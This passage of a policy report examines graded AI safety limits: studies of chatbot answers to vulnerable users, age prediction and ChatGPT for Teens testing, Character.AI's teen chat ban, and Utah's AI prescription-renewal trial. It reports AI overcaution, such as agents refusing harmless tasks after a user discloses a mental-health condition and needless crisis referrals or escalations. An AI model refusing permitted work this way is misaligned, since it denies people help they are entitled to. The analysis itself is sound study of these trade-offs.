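The biographies also exposed a bias. For the same question, two of the models gave users described as having a low body mass index answers that scored about 15 points higher than those they gave heavier users, and Qwen's scored 25 points higher. Body size made a bigger difference than disclosing the disorder. Women also received safer answers than men, and white users safer answers than Black or Asian users, mostly by less than five points. Wang and colleagues think the models may associate eating disorders with thin white women. If so,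 a limit that relied on these models to recognise vulnerability would most often miss people who don't fit the stereotype.

The scores may be somewhat too generous. A clinician who graded a sample of the answers agreed with the AI grader 74% of the time, but the grader underestimated the risk in 18% of cases and overestimated it in 7%.

Tests with simulated teenage users show the same pattern of partial improvement. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and users aged 13 to 17. Twelve clinicians helped write the scenarios and the 22 safety criteria. Half of the design used a standard set-up. In the other half, the chatbot was told the user's age and instructed to focus on safety and avoid making the user emotionally dependent.

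| Share of safety checks failed | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Responding to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

The biggest improvement was in emotional dependence, which the instruction mentioned by name. The failures that could lead to a death did not improve. The instruction combined the user's age with advice on what to do, so the experiment cannot show how much the age alone contributed. Mock and colleagues reached the chatbots through developer interfaces, not through the teen accounts covered in the next section.

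Two smaller results on whether models adapt to a young user's age are mixed. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) reports that models gave their most suitable answers to children's questions when an instruction stated that the user was aged 7 to 11, compared with hints or no information. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026), however, reports that a model that knew the user was a teenager still did worse when a request for recommendations contained no warning word such as "explicit" or "vulgar". The model seems to have reacted more to the wording of the request than to the user's age.

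AI advice can remain less safe for vulnerable people even when the model is told more about their circumstances. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for health and financial advice. Professionals in both fields had written profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability. An AI grader rated the answers 5 out of 7 ("safe") without any information about the user, but 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when given the profile of a highly vulnerable user. Including up to five facts about that user in the question, such as their income or debts, raised the rating only to almost 4. No human experts checked these ratings, so the direction of the differences is more reliable than the exact numbers.

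These experiments seem to conflict with the UK institute's replay, in which telling the model about a real person changed nothing. This may be because a chatbot that learns about a user's eating disorder can still answer the question more carefully, while Mythos 5 would have had to give up its most promising way to complete the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the information about Mythos 5's training to test this.

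Disclosure can have drawbacks when an agent acts on a user's behalf. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave several models 176 tasks in harmful and harmless versions. Some requests came with a bland biography about a job and hobbies, and others added the sentence "I have a mental health condition" to that biography. The disclosure often reduced how much of the harmful tasks the agents completed, but the effect was modest and not statistically reliable for every model.

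The agents also did worse on the harmless tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.5% on these with no biography, 50.7% with the bland one and 44.6% when the user disclosed a mental health condition. GPT-5.2 fell from 62.3% to 55.7% and then 51.9%. More than half of each drop came from the bland biography, so the models were not reacting to the condition alone. The harmful tasks were malicious requests by the user, so the added caution did not protect that user from anything. Yildirim found that the agents also refused harmless tasks more often after the disclosure. These refusals are false restrictions on the people a stricter limit is supposed to help.

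## Tests of age detection and teen protections in chatbots

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the model who the user was, but public chatbots rarely get this information. Children can give a false date of birth when they sign up (the section on surveys and usage records covers how often they do), so the company has to estimate each user's age and decide how sure it must be before it applies a stricter limit.

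### How sure a company has to be

Suppose an account has a probability $p$ of belonging to a minor. Leaving it unrestricted has an expected cost of $p \times C_{\text{missed}}$, where $C_{\text{missed}}$ is the cost of a missed detection. Restricting it has an expected cost of $(1-p) \times C_{\text{false}}$, where $C_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of a false restriction. Restricting is the better choice when

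$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{missed}}}$$

If failing to detect a minor is nine times as bad as wrongly restricting an adult, the threshold for restricting a user is a 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, chance that the user is a minor. A company that waits until a user is more likely than not to be a minor treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

The harm done by each kind of error depends on the product. If a chatbot starts offering erotica to adults, failing to detect a minor does more harm, so the threshold should fall. If the restricted version serves teenagers badly, for instance by refusing to discuss puberty, the restriction does them less good, so the threshold should rise.

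Even a good detector makes many mistakes when most users are adults. Suppose a hypothetical service has 1,000,000 accounts, 10% of which belong to minors, and its detector correctly identifies 90% of the minors and 95% of the adults. It restricts 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, and misses 10,000 minors. A third of the restricted accounts therefore belong to adults.

If missing a teen is nine times as bad as wrongly restricting an adult, using the detector is still much better than restricting nobody or everyone. Counting each false restriction as one unit of harm, the detector's mistakes add up to 10,000 × 9 + 45,000 = 135,000 units, compared with 900,000 for either alternative.

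The same detector gives very different results on services with other shares of minors:

| Share of accounts that belong to minors | Restricted accounts that belong to adults | Cleared accounts that belong to minors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5% | 9.5% |

In the first row, most restricted users are adults, who could reasonably complain. Restricting them is still justified because a restricted account has a 15% chance of belonging to a minor, which is above the 10% threshold. In the last row, even an account that the detector has cleared is close to that threshold. Once minors hold more than about 51% of accounts, as they might on a homework app, the rule is to restrict everyone, so this detector is no longer useful.

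### How OpenAI estimates age

OpenAI announced its age-prediction system in September 2025. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025), the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine had sued the company the previous month, claiming that ChatGPT's conversational warmth had encouraged their son to take his own life. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that when in doubt the company would "play it safe and default to the under-18 experience". In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI made the same commitment for users about whom it had incomplete information, and conceded that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age.

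OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long an account has existed, when its user is usually active, how usage changes over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of conversation. A prediction can change, so an account may move into the teen version after months in the adult one.

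An adult whom the system mistakes for a teen can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government identity document or, in some countries, both. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting that user's age. In the meantime, the adult can keep using the restricted version. Wrongly restricting an adult therefore does fairly little harm, which is an argument for a low threshold for applying the protections.

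TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that ChatGPT had put "more than a few" adult subscribers in the teen version, and suggested that new accounts, late-night use and questions on teenage topics might be the cause. One user threatened to cancel rather than send a selfie. Complaints like these show that some adults are wrongly restricted, but they can't be used to calculate how often this happens.

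The only public accuracy figure is unofficial and covers only minors mistaken for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the system at times judged about 12% of minors to be adults. The article puts the number of under-18 users at about 100 million a week, so that error rate would mean about 12 million missed minors. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, so the 10% share of minors in the invented example is roughly realistic.

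There is still no figure for how many adults the system wrongly restricts. Without one, it is hard to judge the detector by the 12% figure, because a company can catch more minors simply by restricting more people. The 12% also dates from early 2026, and OpenAI may have improved the system since.

The Decoder's article covered OpenAI's plan for an "Adult Mode" that would allow erotic text chats. OpenAI's own wellbeing advisory board unanimously opposed it, partly because minors would find ways in, and the company postponed it indefinitely in March 2026. The threshold rule supports the board's concern. If erotica made missing a minor 19 times as bad as wrongly restricting an adult, instead of nine times, the threshold would fall from 10% to 5%, and OpenAI would have to restrict more adults to justify giving the rest access to erotica.

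### What ChatGPT for Teens changes

In August 2026, OpenAI grouped its protections for minors under the name ChatGPT for Teens and added to them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that users enter this version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. It uses the same underlying model as the adult version, with different settings, instructions and filters.

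| Change | Effect | Type of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive-content filter | Reduces gore, sexual or violent role play and extreme dieting content; teenagers cannot turn it off | Content |
| Rules on emotional language | Tell the model not to use romantic language or imply that it has feelings | Content |
| Study Mode and Study Hours | Give hints and questions in place of finished homework | Capability, but optional |
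| Quiet Hours | Block ChatGPT at times a parent chooses | Full stop for a set period |
| Alerts to parents | Tell a linked parent about possible self-harm or an eating disorder | Independence, but only after the event |
| Break reminders | Suggest that the user stop for a while | Advice only |

Parents with linked accounts can also switch off features such as voice mode and group chats, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*. They cannot read their teenager's conversations. Teenagers can unlink their account at any time, but the parent then receives a notice.

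Most of these changes limit what ChatGPT may talk about. Only the alerts involve another person because of what a teenager writes, and ChatGPT keeps replying without waiting for that person. The product is therefore a good test of whether a company can recognise a vulnerable user and adjust content, but not of limits on the AI's autonomy. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that teenagers can turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. This is in tension with OpenAI's rules, which are meant to discourage emotional dependence.

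### An independent test before and after the launch

Child-safety experts interviewed for *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026) said that OpenAI first had to prove it could be trusted. The most detailed outside check so far comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American advocacy group Common Sense Media. Its researchers tested ChatGPT on teen accounts before the launch, in July and early August 2026, and repeated many of the same prompts afterward. They used more than 4,000 prompts in all. The institute's report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October, rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

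Several protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play before and after the launch. It generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and its advice on friendships, puberty and coming out was mostly suitable for the age group. Clinicians who reviewed the replies to teenagers in crisis judged much of the content to be sound.

The main weakness was in connecting those teenagers with help. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific type of professional or a general medical service. The testers sent these prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

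| Share of replies to the 201 prompts that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT thus missed 26% of the warranted referrals after the launch, up from 23% before. The difference is about six replies out of 201, which could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals, from about 66 replies to 46, is harder to attribute to chance, especially because it was concentrated in a few topics. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for drug and alcohol use. The share of suicide and self-harm replies that gave any resource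 stayed at 88%.

ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though the experts had judged that none of them called for one. The new version therefore both missed real crises and raised false alarms. Lowering the threshold for referrals on every topic would fix the first problem but worsen the second. The Youth AI Safety Institute recommends adjusting the threshold topic by topic instead.

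After the launch, replies to the mental-health prompts became about half as long but harder to read, rising from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level. Almost every reply to a crisis prompt had contained a question before the launch, often about whether the user was in immediate danger, but only 13% did afterwards. Clinicians ask such questions because the answers change what they do next, and without asking them ChatGPT is less likely to detect that a situation is urgent.

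The rules on emotional language made little difference in the test. When a tester wrote that friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied "You don't have to stop talking to me", exactly as it had before the launch. But in the simulations by Mock and colleagues, an instruction to avoid emotional dependence made such failures much rarer. ChatGPT may have had less room to improve because its teen accounts already had some protections in July.

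The testers also detected no difference between accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. The limit changes only once, at age 18. A more graded version could use simpler language for the youngest users, as the institute recommends.

### The dispute over alerts to parents

The testers created more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent, to find out how serious a conversation has to be to trigger a parental alert. They posed as four invented teenagers in crisis and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour, but no alert arrived.

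Four alerts did arrive during the broader testing, all on accounts that had sent hundreds of prompts over several weeks. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first disclosure of a crisis and the other after three days. The two after the launch arrived within an hour. The Youth AI Safety Institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how alarming a single conversation is.

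OpenAI offered another explanation, telling the institute that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying that most of the testing may have ended before the controls were active. This would explain equally well why new accounts produced no alerts and old ones did, since the old accounts had been linked for weeks.

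The institute found that some of the accounts that sent no alerts had been linked for more than three hours. Only those accounts are evidence against OpenAI's explanation, and the institute does not say how many there were. The number matters because eight would indicate a serious fault in the alerts, while two would be thin evidence. Parents could not have known about the delay, because OpenAI added it to its help page only after seeing a draft of the assessment. A family that links its accounts during a crisis gets no alerts for the first few hours, which may be when it most needs one.

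Even a working alert gives the parent little information. The alerts the testers received did not show when the conversation had taken place, and the testers received no more alerts as they kept writing about the same subjects. Teenagers without a linked parent do not get this protection.

### Limits that teenagers can leave

Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats open in Study Mode. ChatGPT puts "@study" in front of each message, and a teenager who deletes this prefix gets the ordinary chatbot. In the test, ChatGPT completed every assignment once the prefix was deleted. Even with the prefix in place, a button labelled "Show me the answer" appeared in 43% of the replies to the linked 13-year-old.

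In *Not safe for kids*, Fried (2026) reports OpenAI's confirmation that teenagers are meant to be able to leave Study Mode. The company chose a flexible default over a lock after consulting teenagers and education experts. That is a defensible way to encourage good study habits, since a bad evening affects only one homework assignment. It would be a poor way to prevent serious harm, and a parent may not realise whether a given setting is meant to encourage good habits or prevent harm.

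Quiet Hours lock the teenager out, but they follow the clock on the teenager's device, so changing the time zone bypasses the lock. The break reminders have a similar flaw, because the system apparently restarts its count with each new chat. The testers saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages, and none in three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. An agent could exceed its harm limit in the same way if every restart reset the count to zero.

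### Accounts registered as adults

All of these protections depend on ChatGPT treating the user as a minor. To test whether it would, the institute's staff registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then behaved like much younger users. Fowler (2026), writing for the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that they sent roughly 1,000 prompts in a week, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT did not move any of the accounts to the teen version.

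The testers eventually wrote outright that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies repeated the age and took it into account, but the accounts stayed in the adult version because the system that controls them is separate from the language model that writes the replies, and it did not act on the information. Parents who see a reply suited to a 13-year-old could easily assume that the teen protections are on.

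According to Fried, OpenAI says that it deliberately waits for several signals before changing an account's status, which may take up to two weeks. Until then, users get some extra content protections, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens. The test shows that an account can stay in the adult version for a week despite many signs that its user is a young teenager, and that stating an age of 13 does not immediately switch the account. The test lasted only seven days, so these accounts might have switched later.

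The threshold rule does not require much evidence, though waiting for more is reasonable if users joke about their age or share an account with a younger sibling. Suppose that only 2% of accounts with an adult birth date belong to minors. To raise the probability that an account belongs to a minor to 10%, a signal has to be about 5.4 times as common among minors as among adults. A week of middle-school homework together with repeated statements of being 13 is surely stronger evidence than that. OpenAI must be using a higher threshold, giving such statements very little weight, or running its predictions too seldom.

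The delay is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's September 2025 promise to use the under-18 version whenever there was doubt. By January 2026, the company was promising only "a safer experience" in such cases, and the intermediate protections fit this looser wording. They are a graded limit of the kind this report covers, with a middle setting for users of uncertain age, but no one outside the company has measured what that setting prevents.

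### How far to trust the test

The Youth AI Safety Institute's funding gives it a possible conflict of interest, though one that would favor a milder verdict than it gave. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* states that the institute is funded by philanthropy and industry, including companies whose products it rates, and that it has full editorial independence. ABC News names OpenAI as one of the funders of Common Sense Media, and in January 2026 Common Sense Media announced that it was joining forces with OpenAI on a youth AI safety measure. Common Sense Media also campaigns for stricter laws, and a harsh verdict helps that campaign.

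The institute acknowledges most of the method's weaknesses. It tested the two versions one after the other, so a change in the underlying model between July and September could explain any of the differences. It did not measure how consistently its reviewers scored the same reply. All the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area, the testers left out voice mode, and people following a script may not write the way a frightened 14-year-old does.

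These weaknesses cast the most doubt on the claim that ChatGPT became worse at handling crises. They cast less doubt on the simpler finding that it missed about a quarter of warranted referrals in both periods, and little on the Study Mode results, which anyone with a teen account can check in a minute. The overall rating depends on the institute's standards as well as its data. To pass, ChatGPT had to offer help in at least 95% of cases for each of five severe harms, and it fell short on three.

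OpenAI also disputes the referral results. It told Fried that its own, larger data show an increase in the hotline information displayed to users under 18 over the same period. That increase could mean that ChatGPT had improved, that more teenagers were in crisis, or that OpenAI had identified more of its users as teenagers. To settle the question, the company would have to publish the share of warranted referrals that ChatGPT made, with clinicians deciding which were warranted.

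### Character.AI removes open-ended chat

Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, banned open-ended chat for users under 18 instead of setting a graded limit. It announced the ban in October 2025, after lawsuits from families of teenagers who had died or come to harm, and said it would take effect by 25 November. In the weeks before that date, it capped these users' chats at two hours a day and then lowered the cap. Teenagers could still use the characters to make stories and videos. To enforce the ban, the company introduced its own age-estimation model and used outside verification services.

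ChatGPT has to recognise first that the user is a minor and then that the minor is in crisis, and the test found mistakes at both steps. Banning open-ended chat for minors has the clear advantage of removing the second step. It also prevents the slow growth of an emotional attachment, which no filter on single messages handles well.

But protection now depends entirely on the first step, detecting age, and mistakes there do more harm. An adult mistaken for a minor gets a more cautious chatbot on ChatGPT but loses the main feature of Character.AI. If that triples the harm of a false restriction while the harm of a missed detection stays the same, the threshold for treating a user as a minor rises from 10% to 25%, and more minors go undetected. If the ban also prevents three times as much harm, the threshold stays at 10%. Teenagers also have more reason to lie about their age when telling the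 truth means losing the main feature.

The ban also removes any benefit teenagers got from the conversations. A lonely teenager may go to friends, or to another chatbot with weaker protections. Whether the ban made teenagers safer depends on what they turned to instead, and Character.AI cannot learn that from its own records.

### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was among the first laws on companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for responding when any user expresses suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's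 social needs over repeated conversations, and it is debatable whether that includes general assistants such as ChatGPT.

The law's extra duties apply only when an operator "knows" a user is a minor, so an operator with poor age detection owes them to fewer users. A strict default gives the company a reason to find out who is an adult. New York's law on AI companions avoids the problem because it has required a suicide-response procedure and regular reminders for users of every age since November 2025.

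Neither law limits the share of minors who may go undetected, how long detection may take or how independently a chatbot may act. Another California law will require companies to turn off certain advertising and data-use settings for teenagers, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. This protects teenagers' privacy but does not affect what the chatbot says to them.

### Privacy and access

Estimating age means watching how people behave. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* objects that such a system accrues "ever more data" in the name of protecting young people, and that the company then uses what it learns to refine the system. Much of this information, such as login times, exists whether or not OpenAI predicts ages. But inferring someone's age from it is a new use, and a rule that OpenAI may use the data only to predict age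 would answer part of the objection.

Checking documents is more accurate but more intrusive. Altman called asking for identification "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes selfies and documents within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Users have to take both companies' word for this. The privacy objection is stronger against Fowler's proposal that OpenAI should either identify teenagers much faster or require stronger checks before anyone gets access. An adult who doesn't want to submit a selfie can currently still use the teen version, but would be shut out of ChatGPT entirely if a strict check were required for access.

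Some adults cannot appeal, either. OpenAI says age verification is not available for every account. People without a suitable camera can show a document instead, but some have neither. Being stuck in a version that avoids gore is a small loss for most purposes, but a larger one for an adult novelist, because Altman planned for the teen version to avoid discussing suicide even in creative writing.

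Protections for teenagers risk cutting them off from help. One of the institute's invented users was a 14-year-old girl who was scripted to warn that her abusive father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. An alert could put her in greater danger even if it correctly detected her crisis, and so could advice to tell a trusted adult if she takes that to mean her father. OpenAI limits what its alerts reveal, but for a child in her position the problem is that an alert is sent at all.

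An alert could go to someone other than a parent. A chatbot could ask whether it is safe to involve someone at home and, if it isn't, put the teenager in touch with a crisis counsellor or a school nurse. That requires a follow-up question, and such questions had almost disappeared from ChatGPT's crisis replies after the launch.

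## Trials that give medical AI more autonomy in stages

A trial in the US state of Utah limits how independently an AI system acts, which most of the protections in ChatGPT for Teens do not. Since January 2026, a system from the company Doctronic has been renewing patients' prescriptions there. A physician checks every renewal at first, and the state may later allow much less checking if the results are good. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the program as the first approved by a US state to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals.

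### What the AI may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. Both sides signed it in October 2025, despite its title. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic for 12 months. In return, the company may renew prescriptions only for the 192 drugs on an attached list, which includes no controlled substances, and only for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The system may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

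A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks this against records from Surescripts, a national prescription network. It then asks whether the drug is working, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. If the answers conflict or the case falls outside clinical guidelines, the system must pass the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point.

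Many of the drugs are fairly harmless, such as vitamins and allergy tablets. But the list also includes blood thinners, antidepressants and diabetes drugs that can push blood sugar too low. Two of the drugs, donepezil and memantine, treat Alzheimer's disease. The system's questions depend on patients noticing and reporting their own symptoms, which someone with dementia may be unable to do.

### From checking every renewal to checking a sample

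The agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Accounts differ on what the number 250 refers to. The agreement counts the first 250 patients, whatever drug they take, but in January 2026 the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) described a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the state changed the rule. The trial was originally due to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group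 and with the office's approval.

The change makes the trial safer. Under the old rule, Doctronic's system could have qualified to renew blood thinners by renewing 250 prescriptions for blood-pressure pills. The original list has nine drug classes. If the state's groups match those classes, physicians will have to check at least 2,250 renewals before all the groups reach phase two. But the classes are broad. One includes both aspirin and the much riskier blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, so 250 renewals made up mostly of aspirin could move all three drugs to phase two.

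Each group is measured in prescriptions rather than patients, so its 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 people. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says that many users come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

Fierce Healthcare reported that the trial was still in phase one seven months into the partnership. The first 12-month term ended in October 2026, and the trial could continue only if the state extended it.

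### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and judged 69% of the escalations to be warranted. For every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

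| What the system did | What the physician decided | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 6 |
| Passed the case to a physician | Agreed that this was warranted | 19 |
| Passed the case to a physician | Found this overly cautious | 9 |

Fierce Healthcare explains that another reported figure, 97%, is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. The second physician reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information. The second therefore accepted about two thirds of those cases.

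This procedure could only raise the score, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved. A second reviewer would probably have questioned some of those too, given how often the two disagreed about the cases they both saw. The 91% figure better estimates how often one physician would have signed the renewal unchanged. Neither figure measures how often harm occurred, since a physician who asks for a blood test has not found that the drug is dangerous.

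The nine overly cautious escalations are false restrictions, and they cause patients some delay. The state called such caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no rush to reduce it. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, but the tuned system would differ somewhat from the one the physicians checked. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, warns of this kind of "scope creep", in which a company changes a product after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Utah could restart the count of 250 after any change that makes the system approve more renewals.

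### What the trial cannot show

Serious mistakes may be too rare to appear in a sample of this size. By a standard rule of thumb, after $n$ cases without an error, the upper end of the 95% confidence range for the error rate is about $3/n$. If physicians check 250 renewals and find no dangerous error, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. Among 20,000 renewals, an error rate of 1.2% would mean 240 dangerous errors. If no dangerous error appeared in phase two either, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%, or 48 errors.

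Phase three would be poor at finding the rest. Suppose the system handles 10,000 renewals a month and makes 10 dangerous errors. A 10% sample has a 35% chance of missing all 10, and a 5% sample has a 60% chance. Some patients could take the wrong drug for the full 90 days.

The reviewers are Doctronic's own physicians, so their employer benefits when they agree with the system. They also judge each renewal from the information the system gathered. If it failed to ask about a recent fall, the physician may never learn of it and may approve the renewal. Reviewers also tire, as the testers of Anthropic's coding agent did. Utah could measure how much its reviewers miss by adding invented patients whose renewals should be refused. The state has started an independent review, which should at least address the conflict of interest.

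The trial also has no comparison group, so its agreement rates cannot show whether the AI system is safer than ordinary renewals. The system could be safer if busy clinics approve renewals after a quick look, but it could be less safe if clinic staff know their patients well enough to notice things it cannot. To find out, Utah would need to randomly assign some patients to ordinary renewals and compare how many in each group ran out of medicine, suffered side effects or went to hospital.

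About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published some safety information in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident, and Doctronic's analyses rated the disagreements between the system and physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system had found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit. The absence of reported incidents is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence of what the system would do alone, because physicians still check every renewal.

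The evidence from before the trial is no stronger. In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them. Both founders co-wrote the study. Diagnosing a new complaint is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

### The medical board's objections and the state's reply

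On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing physicians, called for the state to suspend the trial immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after patients could already use the system. Its main medical argument was that each renewal is a clinical decision, in which a physician can adjust the dose and look for side effects or new drug interactions. Without that reassessment, the board argued, patients may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

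The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that other physicians had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician still approved every renewal in phase one, and that patients must see a clinician regularly. These points are a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but they do not settle whether phase two would be safe. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

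The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a fuller reply in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, which considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's full medical record before renewing a drug. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not declining kidney function or a new diagnosis. The office conceded that such gaps matter most in chronic illness, which is what the trial covers.

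It nevertheless decided against a strict requirement and recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and record the reason when a patient declines. A strict rule could shut out the people who would gain most from easier renewals, since by one estimate 22.1% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. The office also pointed out that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, and that telehealth companies routinely renew prescriptions for patients they have never met.

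Two of the office's other arguments are weaker. One is that physicians review every renewal in phase one, but they stop doing so in phase two. The other is that the drug list excludes medicines that require routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes metformin and statins, for which recent laboratory values are relevant according to the memorandum.

The office did propose stricter terms for the drugs that most worried the boards of medicine and pharmacy. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which make bleeding more likely, the system would have to ask patients about bruising, bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients would also need current laboratory results on file and a physician visit at about day 90. The office proposed similar visits for long-term prednisone, a steroid, and for chlorthalidone,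 a blood-pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts. Utah has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets, from the list.

Mello's objections are partly out of date. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that she criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing results, and noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. The state has since published results, and its memorandum proposes deleting the clause in which Doctronic says it cannot be liable for malpractice. She also objected that physicians use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring patients in, and may then find an unrelated problem. That objection still stands, because even a system that renewed every prescription correctly would remove some of those visits.

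### The FDA's position

Utah can waive only its own rules, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. According to the drug-safety newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* argues that Doctronic's chatbot should probably count as a medical device. Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the legal position unsettled and points to a bill in Congress that would let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval. The bill probably wouldn't be needed if the law already clearly allowed this.

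The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the trial, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (July 2026). This does not mean the FDA has found the system safe. For now, the state that invited the trial is the only regulator deciding whether the system should get more autonomy.

### AI-written acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah went further and allowed an AI system to start a treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the company Nolla Health may use AI to write first prescriptions for acne. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the system was already prescribing for some patients that month.

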